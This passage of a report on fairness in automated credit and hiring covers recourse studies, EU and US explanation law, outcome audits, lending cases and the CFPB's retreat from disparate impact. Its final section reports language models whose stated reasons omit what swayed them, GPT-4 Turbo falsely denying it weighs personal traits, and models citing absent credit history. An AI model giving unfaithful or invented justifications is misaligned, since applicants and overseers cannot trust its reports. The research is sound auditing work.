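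The disparity would remain visible only in how much more income refused applicants needed. Those who rarely moved need 1.5 more income bands on average, and frequent movers need 2.5. Frequent movers make up a third of the refusals in group A and three quarters in group B, so the average is about 1.8 bands in group A and 2.25 in group B.

### Fair predictions and equal recourse

Recourse can be unequal even when approval rates are equal. Suppose another lender refuses 100 of 200 applicants in each group. All the refused applicants in A are one income band short of approval, while in B half of those refused are one band short and half are three bands short. The lender satisfies demographic parity, but refused applicants in B must move up two bands on average, compared with one in A.

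Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, called this "masked inequality" and looked for it in mortgage data. They defined a refused applicant's effort as the smallest weighted total of feasible changes that would get the person approved, with a weight for each feature. On average, refused women needed more effort than refused men, even when the model passed standard tests of fair prediction.

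They then added the gap in effort to the quantity that training minimises, much as joint optimisation does with a gap in predictions. In one version, each feature could change on its own, while in the other, a causal model let one change lead to others, as when a rise in income also improves a person's debt ratio. The first version cut the effort gap by more than half with modest changes in the predictions. The second cut it by more than 90%, but the predictions worsened more and the lender's expected losses rose. The risk-adjusted return on capital fell in both versions but stayed positive.

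These results depend on the weights. If an extra $200 of income is harder for women to get than for men, changes that count as equal effort on the researchers' scale would still take women more effort. Fang and colleagues also suggested that applicants could challenge an unequal burden under Regulation B's "effects test", but the CFPB's April 2026 rule removed that test, also known as the disparate-impact test.

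Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether making a model's predictions fairer also equalises recourse. They used four credit datasets and one about incomes. They trained three types of model on each dataset, with and without three methods of reducing bias in the training data, and used three search programs to find counterfactuals.

- **What-If** picks the most similar person in the data whom the model approves.
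- **NICE** also starts from a real person, but swaps in one feature at a time so that it changes as few as possible.
- **MOC** creates new candidates and improves them over many rounds, which frees it from copying a real person.

The choice of explanation program mattered more than the type of model. With MOC, the gaps between groups in the distance to approval and in the number of features to change were close to zero on all five datasets. What-If put significantly larger burdens on the disadvantaged groups. If few approved people resemble an applicant, What-If has to point to a distant example even when a shorter route exists. Some of the inequality in recourse may therefore come from the lender's explanation software, and the lender could remove that part of the inequality without changing the model.

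The three types of model did not differ significantly, but with only five datasets the test could easily have missed a difference. For distance, the result was close to significant (p = 0.058).

Making the predictions fairer did not reliably make recourse more equal. Reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model, usually brought approval rates closer together but widened the gap in recourse. Preferential resampling, which duplicates or drops records near the decision boundary, did better on both. On the income dataset, however, it improved demographic parity but worsened equal opportunity. The rate at which logistic regression predicted a high income for women rose from 0.32 to 1.12 times the men's rate, but among people who really did have high incomes, it rose from 0.93 to 1.77 times the men's.

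Cavus and Yardimci used small samples, with at most 50 refusals per group in each test and only 14 and 22 for the two groups in German Credit. They also counted a gap as zero whenever it favoured the disadvantaged group, so random variation could add to the measured disparity but never cancel it out.

A further problem is that both papers average over refused applicants, and fairer predictions change who is refused. In the earlier example, half of the lender's refused applicants from B are one band short and half are three. If the lender starts counting savings and this gets the 50 who are one band short approved, B's average effort rises from two bands to three, because the other 50 are still three bands short. By this measure recourse has become less equal, although nobody is worse off and 50 more people have loans. A lender that tracks recourse should therefore follow the same applicants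 before and after a change to its model, instead of comparing averages for two different sets of people.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Neither article mentions credit scores. In many countries, one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan.

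This division was at issue in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023. A German woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The bureau told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the features and weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could not have obtained an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide one. The ruling is less helpful to people whose bank treats the score as one consideration among many.

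In February 2025 the Court explained what people are entitled to learn, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

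This preference for counterfactuals has a drawback, as the example of the small lender showed. A company that chooses to describe only what would have happened with a higher income may tell the person how to get a different decision but leave out the feature that would have made them suspect discrimination.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. When a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and have a human review the decision. If the lender refuses the application, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Unlike the rights in Article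 22 of the GDPR, these apply even when the decision is not solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having a clerk approve each refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer, which in credit is usually the bank, for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. It could matter more for mortgages.

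The starting date of the right in Article 86 is debatable. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter containing the postponed duties for high-risk systems, so people can arguably use the right already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect on 2 December 2027.

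Refused applicants in Europe mostly have to ask for an explanation, whereas US lenders must either send reasons or tell applicants that they can have them. Fewer explanations will therefore exist in Europe to collect and compare, and they will go to the applicants most determined to get one.

### Colorado's disclosure of data

Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give some US applicants more than a short list of reasons. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions that affect customers. When they use it to refuse a loan or a new account, they will have to show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct mistakes.

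This should help people find errors in their data, which participants in the British regulator's experiment caught far more often than flaws in an algorithm's logic. Disclosing the data also removes one of the lender's choices, because the data will include features that the ranking would have left out of a four-reason notice. At the small lender, an applicant in Colorado would learn that the model used how often they moved, even if the notice mentioned only income. They would not necessarily learn that moving had lowered their score by 15 points, or that it had lowered the scores of three times as many people in group B as in group A.

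## Auditing outcomes, and the access it needs

An applicant in Colorado who sees all their own data still cannot see what the lender decided about other applicants. An outcome audit addresses this by comparing a system's decisions or errors across groups. The count of approvals that gave the small lender a ratio of 0.69 was a simple outcome audit. It was easy because the example included each applicant's group, which auditors of US lenders often have to guess.

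### Working out who belongs to which group

The auditor first collects the decisions. That means every application from some period, with the data the model used, the score, the outcome and any override by staff. The file usually lacks race, so auditors estimate it from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group and then adjusts for where the applicant lives. With two groups, the formula is

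probability of B = b × P(area | B) / [b × P(area | B) + (1 − b) × P(area | A)].

Here b is the share of people with that surname who belong to B, and P(area | B) is the share of B's members who live in the applicant's area. If 30% of people with the surname belong to B, and members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in the area, then taking the area into account raises the probability that the applicant belongs to B from 30% to 56%. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

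Wrong guesses can hide or exaggerate a disparity. The table shows what an auditor of the small lender would find after assigning every applicant to one group or the other.

| Labelling | Approved in "A" | Approved in "B" | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 52% | 36% | 0.69 |
| A random fifth of each group has the wrong label | 49% | 39% | 0.80 |
| 100 members of B who rarely moved count as A | 53% | 30% | 0.56 |

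Random mistakes mix the groups, and here they are enough to get the lender just past the 80% rule. The mistakes in the last row are systematic, which could happen because BISG relies on addresses. Members of B who live in mostly-A neighbourhoods are easy to mislabel, and they may also have more stable housing. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when such mistakes inflate a gap and when they shrink it.

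An auditor can avoid a hard cut-off by counting someone with a 56% probability of belonging to B as 0.56 of a member. But if the lender refuses members of B more often than non-members with the same surname and neighbourhood, this method understates the gap in refusal rates.

The method also has political opponents. The US consumer-protection agency's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* calls it "dodgy" and cites a senator's letter about high error rates for racial minorities. The agency was arguing against disparate-impact claims altogether, so it had no interest in fixing the method. Its complaint about errors is fair, but the table suggests an auditor should report how the result changes under different assumptions about those errors.

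### Whether the gap is real

With 500 applicants in each group, the small lender's gap of 16 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 22 points. A tiny lender that approved 13 of 25 applicants from A and 9 of 25 from B would have the same approval rates and ratio, but its interval would run from −11 to 43 points, so it might favour B.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objected for this reason to comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold such as the 80% rule. If both groups had a true approval rate of 44% and a lender had 25 applicants from each, B's observed approval rate would still fall below 80% of A's nearly a quarter of the time. The threshold also misses real gaps at big lenders. If a bank has 500,000 applicants from each group and approves 50% from A and 45% from B, it passes because B's rate is 90% of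 A's, even though the gap amounts to 25,000 loans and chance cannot explain it.

Ferrara's alternative uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also marks a "no-power zone", where the data are too sparse to reveal unfairness even if it exists. An auditor whose data fall in that zone should report that the result is inconclusive, not that the lender passed. This is more likely to happen when auditors look at combined groups such as older Black women, because each combination contains fewer people.

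Auditors then usually compare applicants who are alike in relevant ways. At the small lender, 80% of A and 40% of B pass in income bands 2 and 3, so differences in income do not explain the gap. Among people with the same income and the same record of moving, the gap is zero. Ferrara describes a similar test for rankings from a hidden formula, which removes the influence of the task-relevant features and checks whether group membership still predicts a person's place. But someone has to decide which features are task-relevant, and at the small lender the gap disappears only if the record of moving counts as one.

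### Whether the lender can justify it

Repayment records help with that choice. The small lender gives 25 points to a frequent mover in band 4. Applicants who rarely move get 20 points in band 2 and 30 in band 3. If the penalty is accurate, approved frequent movers should default at a rate between those of these two groups. Suppose the two groups default at rates of 10% and 8%, but the frequent movers at only 5%. The penalty is then too harsh, and the lender is probably refusing frequent movers in band 3 who would have repaid, although it cannot confirm this directly from its records.

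The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, often with the automated searches that FinRegLab tested. Cutting the small lender's penalty from 15 points to 10 raises the ratio to 0.86. If defaults barely change, the lender will struggle to justify the larger penalty.

*Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) proposed running part of this audit before a lender makes any loans. A regulator cannot observe a loan officer's future decisions, but it could apply a model's existing rule to a set of hypothetical applicants and compare the results across groups, much as bank supervisors test how a bank would cope with an imagined recession. The test set can include each person's race and be as large as the regulator likes. If every lender's model is tested on the same applicants, differences between lenders come from their models and not from who happened to apply.

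But the result depends heavily on which hypothetical applicants are in the test set. If 40% of each group in the set moved often, the small lender's card would approve 44% of both, and the regulator would see no disparity. The regulator also needs data on every feature the lender uses, which is hard to get if the lender buys unusual data about rent or shopping. A test on hypothetical applicants also cannot show whether a penalty is justified, since they never repay or default.

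### What each level of access adds

Few auditors can carry out all of these steps, because most see only part of the system.

| What the auditor gets | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | The lender's account of individual decisions | A way to check the account; approval rates by group |
| Queries to the model | Its output for any applicant the auditor makes up | Who really applies, and what staff do with the scores |
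| Decisions with group labels | The actual disparity | What causes it |
| Model internals | The features and calculations behind it | Whether the lender had good reason to use them |
| Training records | Past defaults and refusals, rejected models, reasons for choices | How refused applicants would have repaid |

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. Someone with the model's internals can also run queries but may not know who applies, while someone with labelled decisions can measure a gap without being able to run the model. Queries are good for testing whether a single feature matters, because an auditor can submit two applicants who differ only in that feature and compare the answers. The auditor should also check that the queried model reproduces the lender's logged decisions.

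Explanations are more useful if the auditor also knows people's groups. Ferrara proposes training a second model to guess a person's group from the feature attributions for their decision. At the small lender, the moving attribution is −9 for frequent movers and +6 for everyone else. Guessing "B" for frequent movers and "A" for everyone else is right for 300 members of B and 400 members of A, or 70% of all applicants. Ferrara takes any better-than-chance accuracy as proof that a model treats groups differently. Here it shows that the card relies on a proxy for group, but for most legal purposes that doesn't prove different treatment, because the lender applies the same arithmetic to everyone.

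Explanations alone are a much weaker basis for an audit. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers disputes in which the explanation comes from a party with an interest in the result. Unlike a developer debugging a model, a lender accused of discrimination by an applicant has a reason to pick a flattering explanation, and it controls the model, the explanation method and the settings.

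Bordt and colleagues argued that the explanations are too ambiguous for this purpose. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, give different answers about a complex model, and no independent fact about the model makes one of them correct. Even the small lender can truthfully list either moving or income as its first reason, depending on the comparison group. If the applicant's expert and the lender's expert pick different comparison groups, a judge has no factual basis for choosing either group.

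The judge could ask for access to the model to check the explanations. But with that access, an expert could test the model's decisions directly and would hardly need the explanations. Lawmakers could reduce the ambiguity by prescribing one method and one comparison group. That would stop lenders from choosing their own, although the prescribed method would be just as arbitrary as the others. Popoola and Sheppard see fairwashing, or presenting an unfair model as fair through a misleading explanation, as a risk of all post-hoc explanations and not just a rare abuse.

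### Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, but each couple could see only its own limits. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card.

The department obtained the underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The bank could also explain the decisions that had drawn complaints, citing reasons such as differences in credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories. The department still criticised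 the card's poor customer service and lack of transparency, which had left people guessing at the reasons for decisions.

Better explanations might have prevented this false alarm, but only the group data could show that it was false. Matching men and women on credit history shows whether the bank treated similar records alike, but it is less suited to finding out whether the records themselves put women at a disadvantage, for instance because some wives use a card in their husband's name.

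Upstart, an online lender, used applicants' education in its model. The case began in 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, queried the model by requesting quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid almost $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. The quotes suggested that the college affected the price, but quotes for a few hypothetical borrowers were not enough to determine how Black borrowers fared overall.

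Upstart then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending as an independent monitor. With access to real data and estimates of race, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates. It also found a possible less discriminatory alternative. By the last report, published in 2024, the monitor and Upstart had reached an impasse over whether that alternative was accurate enough. The monitor favoured accepting an alternative if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart objected to giving up accuracy this way.

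A hypothetical example shows why both positions are reasonable. Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 loans and 10% default. The margin of uncertainty is about 0.6 percentage points, so the test cannot clearly distinguish the model from one with a default rate of 10.5%. Yet a real difference of that size would mean 5,000 extra defaults per million loans. Further testing could narrow the margin, but the monitor could not use tests, data or access to the model to determine how many defaults a lender should accept to approve more people from a disadvantaged group.

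Massachusetts had more power over Earnest, a student-loan company. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, so no court ruled on them. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unfair effects. Earnest agreed to introduce such tests and report to the state.

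A reader of Earnest's model could have spotted both the college default rate and the immigration rule. The immigration rule explicitly sorted people by status, so objecting to it required little further evidence. The college default rate was neutral on its face and lenders could plausibly defend it, so the objection to it depended on its effects. Whether such effects matter legally now depends on where the lender operates and what kind of loan it makes.

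### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Until July 2026, the "effects test" in Regulation B closely matched the steps of an outcome audit. The gap in outcomes, the business justification and the less discriminatory alternative all counted as evidence.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test. The agency received about 64,500 comments, many of them hostile, and adopted its proposal unchanged. It relied mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" because of race and other characteristics. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home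 because of race. The CFPB found no such phrase in the credit law. A 1976 Senate report had told courts and agencies they could look at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gave it little weight because Congress enacted the statute, not the report.

Opponents answered that Congress had borrowed the phrase "on the basis of" from *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. They also noted that the Supreme Court had applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, which lacks effects language too. The CFPB replied that a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless that section covered effects. This reply is not very strong, since the agency conceded in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after the section.

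The opponents' appeal to precedent also has weaknesses. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, stresses 50 years of consistent interpretation. But the CFPB counted only two federal appeals courts that had held that the credit law covers disparate impact, with little discussion of the law's text. Two others had assumed that it does without deciding the question.

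The CFPB thought that lenders worried about disparate-impact liability would weigh race when designing their policies, drop useful innovations, and perhaps hold back AI models that could expand access to credit. It also feared that balancing outcomes by race would violate the Constitution. Opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders behaving this way, and that lending to one applicant does not mean denying another. They considered disparate impact especially important for automated models, where intent is hard to prove.

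The small lender's case shows where the two sides differ. If the lender cuts the moving penalty to 10 points for everybody, it treats no individual differently because of their group. But if it makes the change to help B, the CFPB's side would say that the lender based the decision on group membership, while the other side would say that it removed an unnecessary obstacle.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction, although in April 2024 several agencies, including the CFPB and the FTC, had warned in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that opacity makes it harder to know whether a system is fair. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the credit law forbids only intentional discrimination. On 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact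 and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. It argued that intentional discrimination claims are enough, since judges are practised at seeing through neutral excuses, and that many disparities originate outside the institution where they appear.

The practical effect was already visible in the FTC's case against Asbury, a group of car dealers that it accused in 2024 of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. The commission later dropped the credit-discrimination claim because it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have pursued the claim only on the basis of disparate impact.

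Courts may yet reverse the CFPB's change. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over it in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). They also challenged the rule's new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* noted that this was the second suit. The National Fair Housing Alliance had already sued in Washington. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, thought it unclear whether they would accept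 the CFPB's reading.

### What proof of intention would look like

The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if somebody "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm a protected group. The easiest case to prove is a model that uses the protected characteristic itself, though lenders rarely build such models. An auditor could identify one by reading the model, or by querying it with two applicants who differ only in their group.

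Intent is harder to prove when a model uses a proxy. A training program may set the moving penalty at 15 points because that best fits past loans, without anyone intending to discriminate. Evidence of intent has to come from the people who chose the data, the features and the final model. For neutral policies in general, the FTC pointed to the Supreme Court's 1977 *Arlington Heights* decision, under which judges consider the size of the effect, the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure and what the decision-makers wrote or said.

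Suppose the small lender's analysts propose a penalty of 5 points, which fits the repayment data and gives a ratio of 0.86. A manager asks for results by group and then raises the penalty to 15, although this does not improve accuracy. An auditor with the e-mails, the rejected version and the repayment data would have strong evidence of the manager's purpose, but could not determine it from the finished scorecard alone.

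Unequal use of a model can also be evidence. If staff override the cut-off for 10% of applicants from A who scored below it but only 2.5% of those from B, and the applicants are otherwise similar, the lender has to explain the difference. An auditor can find this pattern in the decision logs without inspecting the model.

Showing that a lender knew about a disparity is probably not enough to prove intentional discrimination. In *Feeney*, a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that officials acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If judges apply that standard to credit, a lender that discovers its ratio of 0.69 and keeps the card to save money may be safe from such a claim under federal law.

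Two industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone can never prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may continue to estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. Lenders therefore have less reason to run outcome audits and may worry that the audits would create documents an opponent could later use.

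### Where effects still count

Disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. The housing department proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation in January 2026, and Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law that May. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the NCLC advises borrowers' lawyers to use state laws, and it lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones.

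Several states have tried to fill the gap left by federal agencies. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argued that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). If courts accept that argument, other states' disparate-impact rules could also be at risk. If they reject it, a national lender will still need outcome audits for its customers in states with such rules.

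The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral criterion is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU directives apply this rule to race and sex in services open to the public, including credit. For age, religion and disability, the directives mostly cover only employment, so borrowers have to rely on national law. The 22-year-old who complained that SCHUFA's score is lower for people with short tenancies would therefore have a harder case under these directives than someone who complained of an ethnic disparity.

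Direct discrimination in Europe does not require a hostile motive either. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose scoring used sex, first language, age and place of residence. The company had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Once the tribunal knew how the scoring worked, it did not have to find out what the company had intended.

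European courts also help claimants when the defendant holds all the evidence. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that none occurred. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, evidence that women earn less than men on average is enough to make the employer prove that it does not discriminate. In the 2012 *Meister* case, the Court held that a rejected job applicant has no general right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that national judges may count a refusal to disclose any information against the employer. Both cases concerned employment. If judges applied the same reasoning to credit, a lender's secrecy could help a borrower who had evidence of a group disparity, but the borrower would first need to obtain the group figures.

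## Language models that decide and state their reasons

If a lender uses a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, a borrower who obtains the lender's files may find a written justification for every decision, which no scorecard produces. A small lender could paste in an application, ask whether to approve it, and get back an answer with a paragraph about income and stability.

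A credit scorecard's reasons for a refusal come from the same points that led to it, but a language model writes its justification as it writes any other text, by choosing one likely word after another. Developers train the model to write answers that people rate highly, which does not guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its decision. US lenders must give applicants accurate reasons, so they cannot simply pass on the model's explanation.

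Language models usually predict default from tabular data less well than established models do (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*). Lenders are therefore more likely to use them to read documents, alongside a conventional credit model. Hiring involves more free text, and recruitment platforms already use language models to screen candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

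### How often the stated reasons leave something out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether language models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models to write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. One part of the test used 2,592 questions about social stereotypes. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), each question presents two people or groups who differ in one trait, such as race, age or religion, and asks something that the text never reveals. The models relied on stereotypes to answer but did not mention this in their explanations.

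Later researchers measured the omissions more precisely by adding hints to questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly downloadable models 498 exam questions, with and without a hint such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. It did in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In an earlier test with the same kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

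These models write out long working before the answer that the user sees, and a lender that stores only the answer would throw away most of the useful evidence. In a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts case by case. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed the model, the working mentioned the hint and the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did.

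These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of grading the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam hints are also a poor stand-in for race in a loan application. Developers have trained models not to use race, so it may be less likely to appear in their reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In its examples, the hint shows up as a factual mistake or a strained reading, such as treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. A careful reader could notice these problems. But a credit file often supports both a cautious and a generous reading, so a biased argument about it may not look strained.

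### Mortgage recommendations that change with race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap was about 13 points for applicants with low credit scores. Across the eight models tested, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval.

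Lenders would rarely state an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried hinting at it. Names that most people associate with Black applicants lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points. Naming a city with a large Black population instead raised rates by 0.06 points, but the effect on approvals was not statistically significant.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". The experiment shows this was false. A model's general assurance that it does not discriminate is no better as evidence than a made-up reason for a single refusal.

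Adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14. However, all eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and such instructions have worked less well in later tests.

### Refusal reasons with nothing behind them

Bowen and colleagues collected only decisions and interest rates. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also collected reasons, which the models had to choose from the nine codes that US mortgage lenders report to the government. The study used 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Four small models assessed each application twice, once with the income and minority population figures for its actual neighbourhood and once with those for a mostly White neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan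 area.

Three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often in most of the comparisons, by up to 20.6 points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. The table shows some of the largest differences in reasons among applications that a model refused in both versions.

| Model and applicants | Reason given | Minority-area version | White-area version |
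|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Hispanic areas in New York | "Other" | 51.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas in New York | Collateral | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black areas in Georgia | Credit history | 52.6% | 45.9% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against relying on stated reasons, because the applications contained no credit history. The finance model cited credit history more often for Black areas, but also in nearly half the refusals for White areas. A lender that copied this reason into an adverse action notice would be telling the applicant something it had no evidence for.

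Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The reasons also became vaguer. Without any instruction, models gave "Other" significantly more often for the minority-area version in 20 of 60 comparisons, and with a reminder about the law they did so in 35. Unlike a claim about collateral, "Other" gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute.

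Agarwal and colleagues warned that the missing credit scores may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompt stated the minority share of the population as a number, so these results provide little evidence about subtler proxies. The researchers also did not use the chat format the models were trained on, which could have weakened the fairness instructions in particular.

A language model can introduce bias even if it never decides on a loan. *MortarBench* (2026) tests models that read bank statements for mortgage lenders. It inserts deposits from invented senders and asks the models which deposits might be of foreign origin. Non-English names led the models to label a deposit foreign in 74.0% of cases. If a lender's scorecard then counted foreign deposits against people, a notice that listed "foreign deposits" would correctly describe the scorecard, but neither the applicant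 nor a reader of the scorecard would see that the model had guessed the origin from a name.

### Hiring bias that returns with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a simple instruction against discrimination often failed once the prompt resembled a real vacancy, although it had seemed to work in earlier hiring tests and in the mortgage experiment. They took just over 100 résumés from IT workers, varied only the name and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

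With a bare prompt, race gaps were about 2 points at most. Then the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages.

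Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer made the race gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none.

The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one pair, an engineer with a military background appeared as Tamika Williams and as Todd Baker. Claude called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but treated the same background as a weakness for Baker and recommended rejection. Either justification would satisfy a reviewer who saw it alone, so finding the contradiction requires running the same résumé under both names.

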